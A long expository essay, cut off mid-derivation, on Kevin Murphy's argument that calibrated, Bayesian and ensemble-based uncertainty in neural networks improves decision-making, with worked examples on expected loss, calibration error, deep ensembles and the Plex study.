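# Kevin P. Murphy's case for Bayesian and uncertainty-aware deep learning as a route to reliability

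## Kevin Murphy's work and the basic terms of his argument

Bayesian deep learning applies Bayesian statistics to neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it finds one setting that fits the data well. Every later prediction comes from that setting. A Bayesian method treats the right setting as unknown, assigns probabilities to the many settings that fit the data, and uses all of them to make each prediction. The hope is that the predicted probabilities will better reflect how strongly the data support each answer.

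Kevin P. Murphy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has written three large textbooks, is among the best-known advocates of the probabilistic approach to machine learning. He holds that a model should represent its own uncertainty and that decisions should follow from that uncertainty. Discussions of this position often merge three claims. The first is that decisions need calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match how often predictions turn out right. The second is that averaging over several models improves those probabilities, and the third is that full Bayesian inference over a network's weights is the way to get them. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the third.

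### Career and textbooks

Murphy comes from Ireland and grew up in England. He studied at Cambridge and the University of Pennsylvania, took his PhD at Berkeley, and joined the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2004 after a postdoc at MIT, according to his speaker biography, *Kevin Murphy*, from Khipu, which runs a Latin American AI meeting. He became an associate professor of computer science and statistics at UBC. After getting tenure, he took a sabbatical at Google and stayed. On his university homepage, *Kevin P Murphy*, he says he resigned from UBC and started full-time at Google on 15 May 2012.

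His group there had six researchers inside Google Brain in May 2023, according to Princeton University's *The Four Pillars of Machine Learning*. By the time of the Khipu biography, he managed 28 researchers and engineers at Google DeepMind. They work on generative models, reinforcement learning and robotics as well as Bayesian inference.

Murphy became known outside the laboratory through his textbooks. *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012) is about 1,200 pages long and won the DeGroot Prize for statistics books. It has a full section on Bayesian decision theory, the study of how to choose actions given probabilities and costs, but only about four pages on Bayesian inference for neural networks. Murphy openly favors the Bayesian approach. He titled one section "Pathologies of frequentist statistics", referring to the rival school that defines probability by long-run frequency,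 and ended it by asking why everyone isn't a Bayesian.

In 2012, the year Murphy's textbook came out, a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin, and the field changed soon after. According to the preface to *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction* (Murphy, 2022), he decided in 2018 to write a second edition. By March 2020 he had 1,600 pages and many topics still to cover, and MIT Press told him he would have to split the book in two. When the pandemic came, he left the book for some months to help develop the risk score that Google's exposure notification app used to determine when to warn someone about a possible infection. The two finished volumes share what he calls the "unifying lens of probabilistic modeling and Bayesian decision theory" of the 2012 book.

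Murphy's argument supports Bayesian neural networks in particular less than one might expect. Maladiere (2022), in a reader's notes on *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, reproduces the opening of the introductory volume, where Murphy proposes to treat every unknown quantity, whether tomorrow's temperature or a model's parameters, as a random variable. He argues that probability is "the optimal approach to decision-making under uncertainty" and that it is the language most other sciences already use. These are reasons for using probabilities, but they don't settle whether a network with millions of weights needs a distribution over all of them. In the same volume, Bayesian neural networks appear as one of six entries under regularization, the family of techniques that keep a network from fitting noise.

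The sequel, *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023), goes further into Bayesian deep learning. On the book's page, Murphy (2023) thanks two dozen colleagues who helped write sections and chapters, including Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google and Andrew Wilson of New York University, both prominent in research on uncertainty in neural networks. The sequel is therefore weaker evidence of Murphy's personal opinions than the 2012 book.

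### Interviews and talks

In January 2015, Murphy appeared on the podcast *Talking Machines*. Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2015) lists the topics as his textbook and the Knowledge Vault, a Google project that extracted facts from web pages and estimated the probability that each was true. In September 2022, he was a guest on *Learning Bayesian Statistics*. His team was then working on generative models, optimization and other "basic" research, according to Podchaser's *#68 Probabilistic Machine Learning & Generative Models, with Kevin Murphy* (2022).

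In 2023 he gave a series of talks that followed the structure of the new book. They were usually called "the four pillars of machine learning", meaning prediction, control, discovery and generation. He spoke at UBC on 2 February, where the statistics department's graduate students had chosen him as that year's van Eeden speaker, and later at Princeton, New York University and a summer school in Ghana, among other places. Two of the abstracts are relevant to his case. In the one for UBC Statistics' *A Probabilistic Perspective on the Field of Machine Learning* (2023), he counts "robust prediction under distribution shift" and data-efficient online decision making among his own contributions. In the one for NYU's *A unified, decision-theoretic view of machine learning* (2023), he recasts all four pillars as decisions. Prediction is a one-shot decision, and control is a sequence of decisions.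 Discovery is a decision whose loss (the penalty for being wrong) nobody can observe directly. Generation is a decision whose loss is ambiguous, because there is no agreed way to score a slightly worse image.

That last scheme is quite ambitious. If even image generation is a decision problem, then a model without usable probabilities is missing something in every part of the field. But organising machine learning around decisions doesn't show that any particular method makes better ones.

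The most explicit statement about uncertainty comes from Murphy's March 2025 talk on sequential decision making at Khipu in Chile. In this setting, a model receives data one item at a time, makes a prediction, sees the outcome and updates. In his slides, Murphy (2025) contrasts his approach with online gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a single setting of the weights after each observation. He objects that this method has "No model of uncertainty (needed for decision making)" and needs lots of data. His approach instead updates a probability distribution over the weights, using algorithms that include one introduced by Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024) in *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (bong)*.

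Murphy concedes in the slides that standard Bayesian updating is sensitive to outliers and to a wrong model of how measurements arise, so a few corrupted readings can throw off the whole distribution. He also lists scaling up to large neural networks as future work. As of March 2025, then, he presented these particular methods as promising at modest size but unproven at the size of the models most people use.

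Since then his talks have moved towards agents, systems that take actions in sequence. His list *Some recent talks by Kevin Murphy* includes "From Generative AI to Agentic AI" for August 2025 and a workshop talk on code synthesis for April 2026. The slides for the latter, *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), start with the poor moves that large language models make when they play games directly. In one chess competition, 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, came from illegal moves. Murphy describes two remedies. One is for a language model to write a program that simulates the game, which a conventional search algorithm then uses to plan. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2026), with Murphy as last author, develops this approach. The other is for the language model to write a program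 that checks each proposed move before it is played. With such a checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only legal moves in all 145 games of a test suite.

In Murphy's latest answer to bad decisions by a large model, probability has moved into the planning and search, while the network is conventional. In card games, the planner reasons over a distribution of hands that the opponent might hold. To decide which draft program to repair next, Murphy uses Thompson sampling, a rule that picks an option at random according to the chance that it is the best one. He also gives an example of a badly specified model, in which a program that treats a four-sided die as six-sided assigns a third of the probability to outcomes that can't occur. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the move checker rejects moves that the rules forbid without using calibrated confidence.

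### The kind of safety at issue

Suppose a classifier gives a 99% probability that a mole is harmless, although the photograph is unlike anything in its training data. The doctor sends the patient home, but would have ordered a biopsy if the probability had been 60%. Murphy's argument addresses failures like this, in which a decision goes wrong because the model is mistaken but reports high confidence. The goal is reliability, meaning consistent performance across real settings, which includes uncertainty, robustness and adaptation to new data.

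AI safety also covers larger fears, such as systems that deceive their developers or pursue goals of their own. Murphy's case for probabilistic models does not depend on any view about these fears, so someone who thinks them far-fetched can still accept all of it. A perfectly calibrated system could still serve a bad purpose, because its probabilities describe what is likely to happen and do not determine its goals.

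### Uncertainty, the posterior and model averaging

A drawer holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone takes a coin without looking and prepares to toss it.

A model's predictive uncertainty is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for a given input. Here the model gives heads a probability of 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. That number reflects two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the right model, in this case which coin it is. More data can reduce it, and after a few hundred tosses there is hardly any doubt left. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the data. Even someone who knows the coin is fair cannot predict the next toss with better than 50% accuracy, however many earlier tosses they have seen. Collecting more data is therefore a sensible response only to epistemic uncertainty.

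Now the coin comes up heads three times in a row. The *posterior* is the probability distribution over a model's parameters after seeing the data, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $D$ for the data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The probability of three heads is $0.5^3 = 0.125$ for the fair coin and $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for the loaded one. Since both coins were equally likely at the start, the posterior probability of the loaded coin is $0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125)$, or about 0.85.

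What should one predict for the fourth toss? Picking the likelier coin and forgetting the other gives 0.9 for heads. A *Bayesian model average* instead weights each setting's prediction by its posterior probability: $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.5$, which is about 0.84. The answer is more cautious because it still allows for having the wrong coin. For parameters that vary continuously the sum becomes an integral, and for most neural networks nobody can compute it exactly. In the Khipu slides Murphy therefore approximates it by drawing $K$ settings $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^K$ from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Without the time subscripts that he uses, this is

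$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \theta^k)$$

where $x$ is the new input and $y$ the output to predict.

### Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles

A *Bayesian neural network* is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The simplest case has a single weight $w$ and gives the probability of "yes" as $1/(1 + e^{-wx})$. Ordinary training might settle on $w = 1$ even if the data support 0, 1 and 2 equally. A Bayesian network would average the predictions from all three weights. For an input of $x = 1$ this makes little difference, since the single setting gives 0.73 and the average is 0.70. At $x = 4$, far from any training example, the single setting gives 0.98, but the average is 0.83 because a weight of 0 still gives 0.5. The method is appealing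 because it lowers confidence where the data leave the answer uncertain.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the posterior over them can't be computed exactly. RBC Borealis notes in *Bayesian neural networks* that a deep network's posterior can't even be written in closed form. Every Bayesian neural network of useful size therefore uses an approximation, and when one performs badly, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is Bayes' rule, the prior (the distribution over weights before any data) or the approximation.

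A *deep ensemble* avoids computing the posterior. It averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. If five networks give a photograph "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30, the ensemble predicts 0.70. The average would be the same if all five gave 0.70, but their agreement would suggest that the photograph is blurry, whereas the spread in the first case suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify it.

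Murphy distinguishes ensembles from Bayesian model averaging, although the arithmetic looks just like the sum over $K$ samples above. His 2012 textbook has a section headed "Ensemble learning is not equivalent to Bayes model averaging", and his 2022 textbook has a similar heading. A Bayesian average assumes that one setting is right but unknown. After a thousand tosses it would put practically all its weight on one coin, whereas an ordinary ensemble gives each member a fixed share however much data arrives. Good test results for a deep ensemble therefore support averaging over models, but a further argument is needed before they support Bayesian inference.

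### Calibration and distribution shift

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days is calibrated at that level if it rains on 70 of them.

The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one takes a model's $n$ predictions and sorts them into $M$ bins by confidence, that is, by the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. For each bin $B_m$ one compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

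$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\, \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \,\bigr|$$

For example, a model might make 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 24 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

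A low ECE does not prove that a model is good. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that predicts "healthy" with 90% confidence for every patient has an ECE of zero but never detects a case. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

It also depends on where the test data come from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier trained on one hospital's scans may have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95% there. If another hospital with a different scanner installs it, the average confidence may stay at 0.95 while accuracy falls to 75%. The ECE at the second hospital would then be at least 0.20, and the staff would not know that accuracy had fallen until someone checked the classifier's answers.

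## The theoretical argument: calibrated probabilities make better decisions

A doctor who learns that a scan has a 15% chance of showing a tumor must decide whether to order a biopsy. The right choice depends on both that probability and how much worse a missed tumor is than a needless biopsy. In his 2022 textbook, Murphy bases his case for probability on a rule for using probabilities to choose actions.

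### Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss

The rule comes from Bayesian decision theory. Once Murphy has a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, he lists the available actions and assigns a loss $\ell(y, a)$ to taking action $a$ when the truth is $y$. The best action for an input $x$ is the one with the lowest expected loss:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\, \ell(y, a)$$

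A policy's overall expected loss is the average of its expected losses on individual inputs, so choosing the action with the lowest expected loss for each input also minimizes the overall loss. If the probabilities are the true ones, no other policy can do better on average.

Murphy illustrates the rule with a doctor who must decide whether to give a patient an expensive COVID-19 drug with bad side effects. Giving the drug carries a loss of 8 units whether or not the patient is infected. Withholding it from an infected patient carries a loss of 60 if the patient is young and 10 if the patient is old. After a positive test, the probability of infection is about 0.795. Withholding the drug from a young patient then has an expected loss of 47.7, so the doctor should prescribe it. For an old patient the expected loss is 7.95, just under 8, so the doctor should not. The same probability leads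 to different actions because withholding the drug is worse for a young infected patient. The decision for the old patient is very sensitive to small changes in the probability, and a value of 0.81 would reverse it.

In another of Murphy's examples, a forager finds an iris that could be Setosa, Versicolor or Virginica. Murphy supposes that Setosa and Versicolor are tasty and that Virginica is poisonous. His loss table assigns a loss of 10 to mistaking Virginica for either edible species and a loss of 1 to every other error.

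Suppose the forager has a deep ensemble of three networks, A, B and C. They give Virginica probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, and give Versicolor the rest. (These probabilities are illustrative and come from no trained model.) The expected losses are as follows:

| Forecast | Probability of Virginica | Expected loss of answering "Versicolor" | Expected loss of answering "Virginica" | Best action |
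|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | Eat |
| Network B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 | Eat |
| Network C | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.60 | Leave |
| Average | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.85 | Leave |

The better choice switches from eating the flower to leaving it when the two expected losses are equal. If $p$ is the probability of Virginica, that means $10p = 1 - p$, or $p = 1/11$, about 0.09. A forager who used only network A would have eaten the flower, as would one who took a majority vote of the three networks, because two of them put $p$ below this threshold. Averaging the probabilities includes C's higher value of $p$, which is enough to bring the average above the threshold. All four forecasts make Versicolor more likely than Virginica, so a forager who simply picked the most probable species would eat the flower whichever forecast they used.

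The rule also covers abstaining. *Selective prediction* lets a model abstain, or defer to a person, when it is uncertain. Abstaining is just one more action with its own cost, and the model should take it whenever that cost is below the expected loss of every answer. When all errors cost the same amount $\lambda_e$ and abstaining costs $\lambda_r$, the model should answer only if its most probable class has a probability of at least

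$$1 - \frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_e}$$

If an error has a loss of 10 and consulting a botanist has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.9. Network A, at 0.98, would answer, but the ensemble, at 0.85, would defer to the botanist. Murphy illustrates the rule with Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its estimated confidence in an answer was high enough.

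A system can learn to choose actions directly, without estimating probabilities. This can work well for a single task where the harm from each kind of error is fixed, because the system only has to land on the correct side of one threshold. A forager who believes 0.15 when the truth is 0.30 still leaves the flower alone. Probabilities become valuable when the harm varies between users or changes over time, because the same forecast can then serve a young patient and an old one without retraining. Good decisions therefore don't always require calibrated probabilities, but they are very useful when a model's designers don't know in advance how people will use its output.

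### Why averaging several models helps

The argument so far requires only one network. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that the case for averaging over several depends on how well the data determine the weights. They describe ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that puts all the posterior probability on one setting of the weights. If the true posterior has a sharp peak there, averaging over it changes almost nothing. But a network with millions of weights and only thousands of training examples has many settings that fit about equally well, and these can disagree about new inputs. Averaging their predictions should improve accuracy and calibration the most in this case.

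Training searches for weights with low loss, and Wilson and Izmailov point to earlier research that found broad valleys of such weights. These valleys take up a large share of the space of possible weights, so they dominate the Bayesian average. The average would add nothing if every point in a valley gave the same predictions, but different points can give different predictions on test data.

There is also a simple mathematical guarantee that needs no Bayesian assumptions. One common score for a forecast is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true answer. For any $K$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_K$ of the answer that turns out to be true,

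$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(-\log p_k\right)$$

The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average. If the flower is Virginica, the ensemble's log loss is 1.90, against the three networks' average of 2.78. If it is Versicolor, the losses are 0.16 and 0.19.

Even with this guarantee, the best member can beat the ensemble, as C does if the flower is Virginica and A does if it isn't. The guarantee also doesn't hold for every loss function. If the flower is Versicolor, the ensemble throws away a good meal, for a loss of 1, whereas following one of the three networks at random would give an average loss of only a third.

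Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, give a stronger result for large samples. They study six ways of combining models, including Bayesian model averaging, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and stacking, which learns the combination's weights from data. For each, they identify conditions under which the combination, with enough data, predicts at least as well as any of its components. Only one of the six methods is Bayesian model averaging, so the result supports averaging in general but gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian kind.

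### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Murphy has warned since 2012 that ensembling is not Bayesian model averaging. The earlier coin example shows why the difference can matter. Suppose someone has secretly swapped the coin for one that lands heads seven times in ten. The person tossing it still assumes that it is either fair or lands heads nine times in ten. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule favors the fair coin by more than 1,200 to 1. The Bayesian average therefore predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.5, while an equal average of the two assumed coins predicts 0.7, the correct probability.

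The equal average was right by luck in this case, but a method that fitted the weights to the tosses would have found the same answer. An ensemble can represent mixtures that match none of its members, which a Bayesian average can't do once all its weight is on one candidate.

His 2023 sequel covers deep ensembles in the chapter on Bayesian neural networks, under methods for approximating the posterior, which at first looks like a reversal. This treatment is close to the view of Andrew Wilson, a contributor to the book, but the web page for *Probabilistic Machine Learning* does not list who contributed to which chapter, so we can't tell from it who wrote the passage.

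In *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, an essay on a New York University website, Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian inference, although researchers often presented them as a non-Bayesian competitor when the method first became popular. They argue that the goal is to compute the integral that defines the Bayesian average, and that sampling from the posterior is only one way to do it. Many standard Bayesian approximations explore the area around a single solution, where the predictions may be similar. Networks trained from different starting points reach different regions, so they capture more of the variety that matters to the integral. In their experiments, deep ensembles came closer to the Bayesian predictions than standard Bayesian approximations did.

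*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further and classifies deep ensembles as a type of Bayesian neural network. Empirical Bayes means using the data to choose the prior, usually by picking the one under which the observed data were most probable. If the prior is unrestricted, the chosen prior puts all its probability on the weight settings that fit the data best. Those settings fit equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Averaging the predictions from a few of these settings equally gives a deep ensemble.

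The derivation is neat, but it uses the word "Bayesian" loosely. A prior is supposed to describe what one believed before seeing the data, but this one uses the same data twice, so the decision-theoretic argument for Bayes' rule doesn't automatically apply to it.

Murphy's two positions are compatible because they apply to different cases. His warning applies when data are plentiful or no candidate model is true, while his reading of ensembles as approximate Bayes applies to networks whose data still leave many parameter settings plausible. For someone choosing a method, whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian matters less than how well it predicts.

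### Wrong models, priors and losses

The swapped coin also illustrates the most serious objection to the theory, which is that minimizing expected loss is optimal only relative to the assumed model, prior and loss. The person tossing the coin followed Bayes' rule perfectly but became almost certain of something false, and more tosses would have made them even more certain of it.

Wilson and Izmailov respond by making the model flexible enough to include the truth. They ask which curve to fit to monthly airline passenger numbers: a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial with ten thousand terms. Most audiences choose one of the simple curves for fear of fitting noise. Wilson and Izmailov prefer the huge polynomial because it includes the other two as special cases and the real process is surely more complicated than a cubic. A model that can't represent the truth will converge to a wrong answer,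 as happened with the coin.

But a more flexible model depends more on its prior. As Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge, a model that spreads probability too evenly over all possible datasets also learns slowly, even if the truth is among them. They think a neural network's architecture supplies much of the needed prior information. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small filters across a whole image, which suits the structure of photographs. This is plausible for images, but it is an empirical claim about particular networks, not a consequence of probability theory.

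The prior causes more trouble when the average is taken over several distinct models. Bayes' rule then weights each model by its marginal likelihood, the probability it assigned to the data before being fitted to them. *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that any model choice or average based on this quantity depends very heavily on the prior.

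A small calculation shows how heavily a comparison between models can depend on the prior. Suppose 100 measurements average 0.25, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The first model sets the true effect to zero. The second treats the effect as unknown, with a normal prior centered on zero. Both models start at even odds. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the second model ends with a probability of 69%. If the standard deviation is 10, it ends with 19%. Widening the prior therefore reverses which model is favored, even though the second model's estimate of the effect only moves from 0.248 to 0.250.

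Nobody has firm beliefs about the individual weights of a neural network, so a prior over them is hard to judge. Some Bayesian networks predict better with a cold posterior, which counts the evidence more than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a poor prior is one suspected cause. One response to a wrong model is generalised Bayes, which replaces the likelihood with another loss. Murphy has worked on this approach.

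The loss is the easiest of these assumptions to examine. The forager should leave the flower as long as poisoning is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a missed meal, so the exact figure of 10 hardly matters. For the doctor with the old patient, a small change in the losses could change the best action. Checking how much the numbers can change without affecting the decision is often more informative than arguing about their exact values.

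### What calibration does and doesn't guarantee

Calibration partly removes the need to trust the model's assumptions, because one can check it without relying on them. If a forecaster is calibrated, acting on the stated probabilities as though they were true gives the lowest average loss of any policy that uses only those probabilities. To that extent, the claim that calibrated probabilities make better decisions is sound.

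The restriction to "only those probabilities" is important. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 flowers a 0.15 probability of being Virginica, and 150 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated. But half the flowers grow on wet ground, where 28% are Virginica, and half on dry ground, where only 2% are. A forager who uses only the model's probabilities leaves all 1,000, for a loss of 850 from missed meals. One who also looks at the ground eats the 500 from dry ground and leaves the rest, for a loss of 100 from ten poisonings and 360 from missed meals, or 460 in all.

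So calibration on average does not guarantee an accurate probability for each input. In medicine, the wet and dry ground could correspond to two groups of patients, with the model consistently underestimating the risk for one of them. Checking calibration separately for known groups helps, but nobody can check it for every individual, because each patient has only one outcome.

### Murphy's answer to "Why isn't everyone a Bayesian?"

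Murphy discusses some of these doubts in a short section of the 2022 book called "Why isn't everyone a Bayesian?" The title comes from a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron, a frequentist statistician. Efron granted that the theoretical arguments for Bayesian inference were powerful but said that twentieth-century statistics had been mostly non-Bayesian. Murphy thinks this is changing, and cites journals that have banned p-values, the standard frequentist measure of evidence.

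Murphy concedes that computation has traditionally been a barrier, though he considers it less of one now that computers are faster and algorithms better. That is fair for most statistical models but less convincing for large neural networks. Murphy still listed scaling up to them as future work in 2025.

More fundamentally, Murphy concedes that a Bayesian analysis is only as correct as its modeling assumptions. But he argues that frequentist methods make assumptions too, and that one can test them against data, for example by checking predictions on examples held back from training. He closes with the statistician Donald Rubin's advice that applied statisticians should be Bayesian in principle but make sure their procedures are calibrated in practice.

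This is a sensible position, but if the final test is how often predictions come true, a method with no Bayesian derivation can pass it too. Rubin's advice strongly supports calibrated probabilities, but it supports a posterior over network weights only if that posterior is better calibrated than alternatives that need less computation.

### The dispute over epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Murphy's 2022 book, like most of the field, divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Researchers usually measure both with entropy, which is zero for a fully confident forecast and one bit for an even choice between two answers. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged forecast. The average entropy of the individual members' forecasts counts as aleatoric, and the remainder counts as epistemic. For the iris ensemble, the total is 0.61 bits, of which 0.44 are aleatoric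 and 0.17 epistemic.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues criticize this practice in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They argue that researchers use the two words for several different quantities and that the standard formulas can be poor estimates of what they are meant to measure. In the iris example, the irreducible uncertainty about the flower is 0.14 bits if network A is right and 0.97 if C is right. The figure of 0.44 is an average of guesses, so it would change as more data showed which network to believe, even though aleatoric uncertainty is by definition the part that more data can't remove.

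They propose defining uncertainty in terms of the decision instead, as the expected loss of the best available action, which is 0.85 for the forager. The reducible part is how much further information is expected to lower that loss. Suppose the three networks are equally likely to be right and a test could reveal which one is. The forager's expected loss after the test would be 0.20, 0.30 or 0.60, depending on the result, or 0.37 on average, so the test is worth up to 0.48. Uncertainty measured in bits can't give this value because it doesn't account for how harmful the poison is.

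The critique relies on expected-loss minimization, but it undermines the habit of reading the two entropy figures as facts about the world. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that these figures can still help in choosing which data to collect next. Murphy uses the distinction for the same purpose in his book.

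## Experiments by Murphy and his co-authors

Murphy has helped test these ideas on two kinds of network. In 2022, he and 25 co-authors from Google and Oxford published a study of large pretrained models for images and text. Since 2021, he has also worked with a smaller group on much smaller networks that learn from one observation at a time and must act on what they have learned so far.

### Plex and its definition of reliability

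In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) divide reliability into uncertainty, robustness and adaptation to new data. They want a single model to do well at all three without adjustments for each task. The paper credits Murphy as an advisor on the project's direction and narrative, so the experiments are mainly other people's work.

The study used ten types of task. Four concern uncertainty: calibration, selective prediction, detecting inputs that belong to none of the training classes, and matching the spread of opinion among human labelers. Three test accuracy on familiar data, on changed inputs (such as drawings of dogs instead of photographs), and on groups that were rare in training. The other three test how well a model learns from a handful of examples, how good its uncertainty estimates are after that learning, and how well it chooses which examples people should label next. The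 tasks cover 40 datasets, 14 for adapting the models and 26 for testing them under distribution shift.

Tran and colleagues built their models, called Plex, on two existing designs, the Vision Transformer for images and T5 for text. The largest image model had about 325 million parameters, and the largest text model had about 880 million. They pretrained image models on as many as four billion web images, then finetuned them by continuing to train them on data for a particular task.

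### How Plex adds uncertainty to a large network

A deep ensemble of four networks costs about four times as much to train and run as a single network. BatchEnsemble, one of the methods in Plex, gets several members from little more than one. Each layer has a weight matrix $W_0$ that all members share. Member $i$ also has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Multiplying every entry of $r_i$ by every entry of $s_i$ gives a matrix of the same shape as $W_0$, which then rescales $W_0$ entry by entry:

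$$W_i = W_0 \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

If the shared matrix has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and a member has $r = (1, 0.5)$ and $s = (1, 2)$, then the rescaling matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0.5, 1), and the member's weight matrix has rows (2, 2) and (2, 3). Another member would get different weights from the same shared matrix. In the largest image model, a layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 has about 4.2 million shared weights, and each member adds only 5,120 numbers.

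Sharing a weight matrix limits how much BatchEnsemble's members can differ. Each member can only strengthen, weaken or flip the sign of whole rows and columns of the matrix, and Plex normally applies the method only to the last two blocks of the network. Wilson and Izmailov argued for deep ensembles because separately trained networks find quite different solutions, and BatchEnsemble gives up some of that variety.

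Plex also changes the final layer. One option is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that becomes more uncertain far from the training data. The network turns an input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the layer calculates the variance of its output as

$$\mathrm{var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top (I + \Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one training example. Suppose there are two features and all 99 training examples have the values (1, 0). A new input with the same values gets a variance of 0.01, but an input with the values (0, 1) gets a variance of 1. This is approximate Bayesian inference, but only over the final layer.

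The other option is a *heteroscedastic* layer, in which the amount of noise depends on the input. It puts a Gaussian distribution over the network's class scores. A photograph that could show a husky or a wolf can then have widely varying scores for those two classes and steady scores for the rest. This layer models aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement among labelers, while the Gaussian process responds to unfamiliar inputs. The final image model combined BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer, and the final language model combined BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian process, but neither model has a posterior over all its weights.

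### What Plex improved

On familiar image data, the additions cut the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by about half. The error was already generally below 2.5%, so the absolute gain was small. On shifted image data, the improvement was about three percentage points, with a similar improvement for language. The mid-sized language Plex, with 250 million parameters, was on average better calibrated than the plain model with 880 million, so for language, the method affected calibration more than model size did.

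Tran and colleagues also trained models to detect diabetic eye disease from scans of American patients, then tested them on scans of Indian patients taken with different equipment. Each model referred a growing share of its uncertain cases to an expert, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the rest. Averaged over referral rates, Plex scored 90.4%, the plain model 89.5%, and a model with only the heteroscedastic layer 91.2%. But for every model, beyond certain referral rates, referring more cases *lowered* accuracy on the rest. The models were underconfident about some correct diagnoses and overconfident about some mistakes. Selective prediction is supposed to help under distribution shift, but here the shift had made the probabilities it depends on less reliable.

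### Scale and method

Moving from the small image model to the medium one, or from the medium to the large, takes about four times as much computation. So does replacing a single network with an ensemble of four. Tran and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that adding ensemble members helped, but a single larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones.

They also measured how well a model's training loss on the web images used for pretraining predicted its reliability. The correlation with the overall reliability score was −0.98, so models that fitted those images better were almost always more reliable. The correlation with the uncertainty score alone was −0.76. Training loss explained about 95% of the variance in the overall score but only about 58% of the variance in the uncertainty score.

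The overall score is an unweighted average of 139 measurements, many of which reward some form of accuracy, so the very high correlation is less surprising. When Murphy and his co-authors looked at individual tasks, calibration had a weaker link to pretraining performance than most others. Fitting the final task's own data more closely didn't help much. The correlation between training loss on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and the uncertainty score was just 0.04.

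These results support using larger models to improve accuracy and most kinds of robustness. They also support adding an uncertainty method that takes little extra computation, because scale alone did not produce all the calibration gains. They provide little evidence about full Bayesian inference over the weights, which Plex did not attempt. The closest method to it in the language comparison was Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and averages the resulting predictions. It did best at detecting toxic comments, where only about one in ten training examples was toxic, but Plex generally beat it on the other language tasks at the larger model sizes.

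Plex is now a historical result. Its models are tiny by current standards, and they assign labels instead of writing long answers.

### A network's weights as something to track

In his work on online learning, Murphy treats learning as a tracking problem. The Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation, estimates the position of a moving object from noisy measurements. Its estimate has a mean and a variance, and each measurement updates both. In the Khipu slides, Murphy (2025) replaces the unknown position with a network's weights and treats each new example as a noisy measurement of them.

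With a single weight and the prediction $\hat y = wx$, the calculation fits on a few lines. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the current mean and variance of the weight, and $R$ the variance of the measurement noise. After observing $y$, the filter computes

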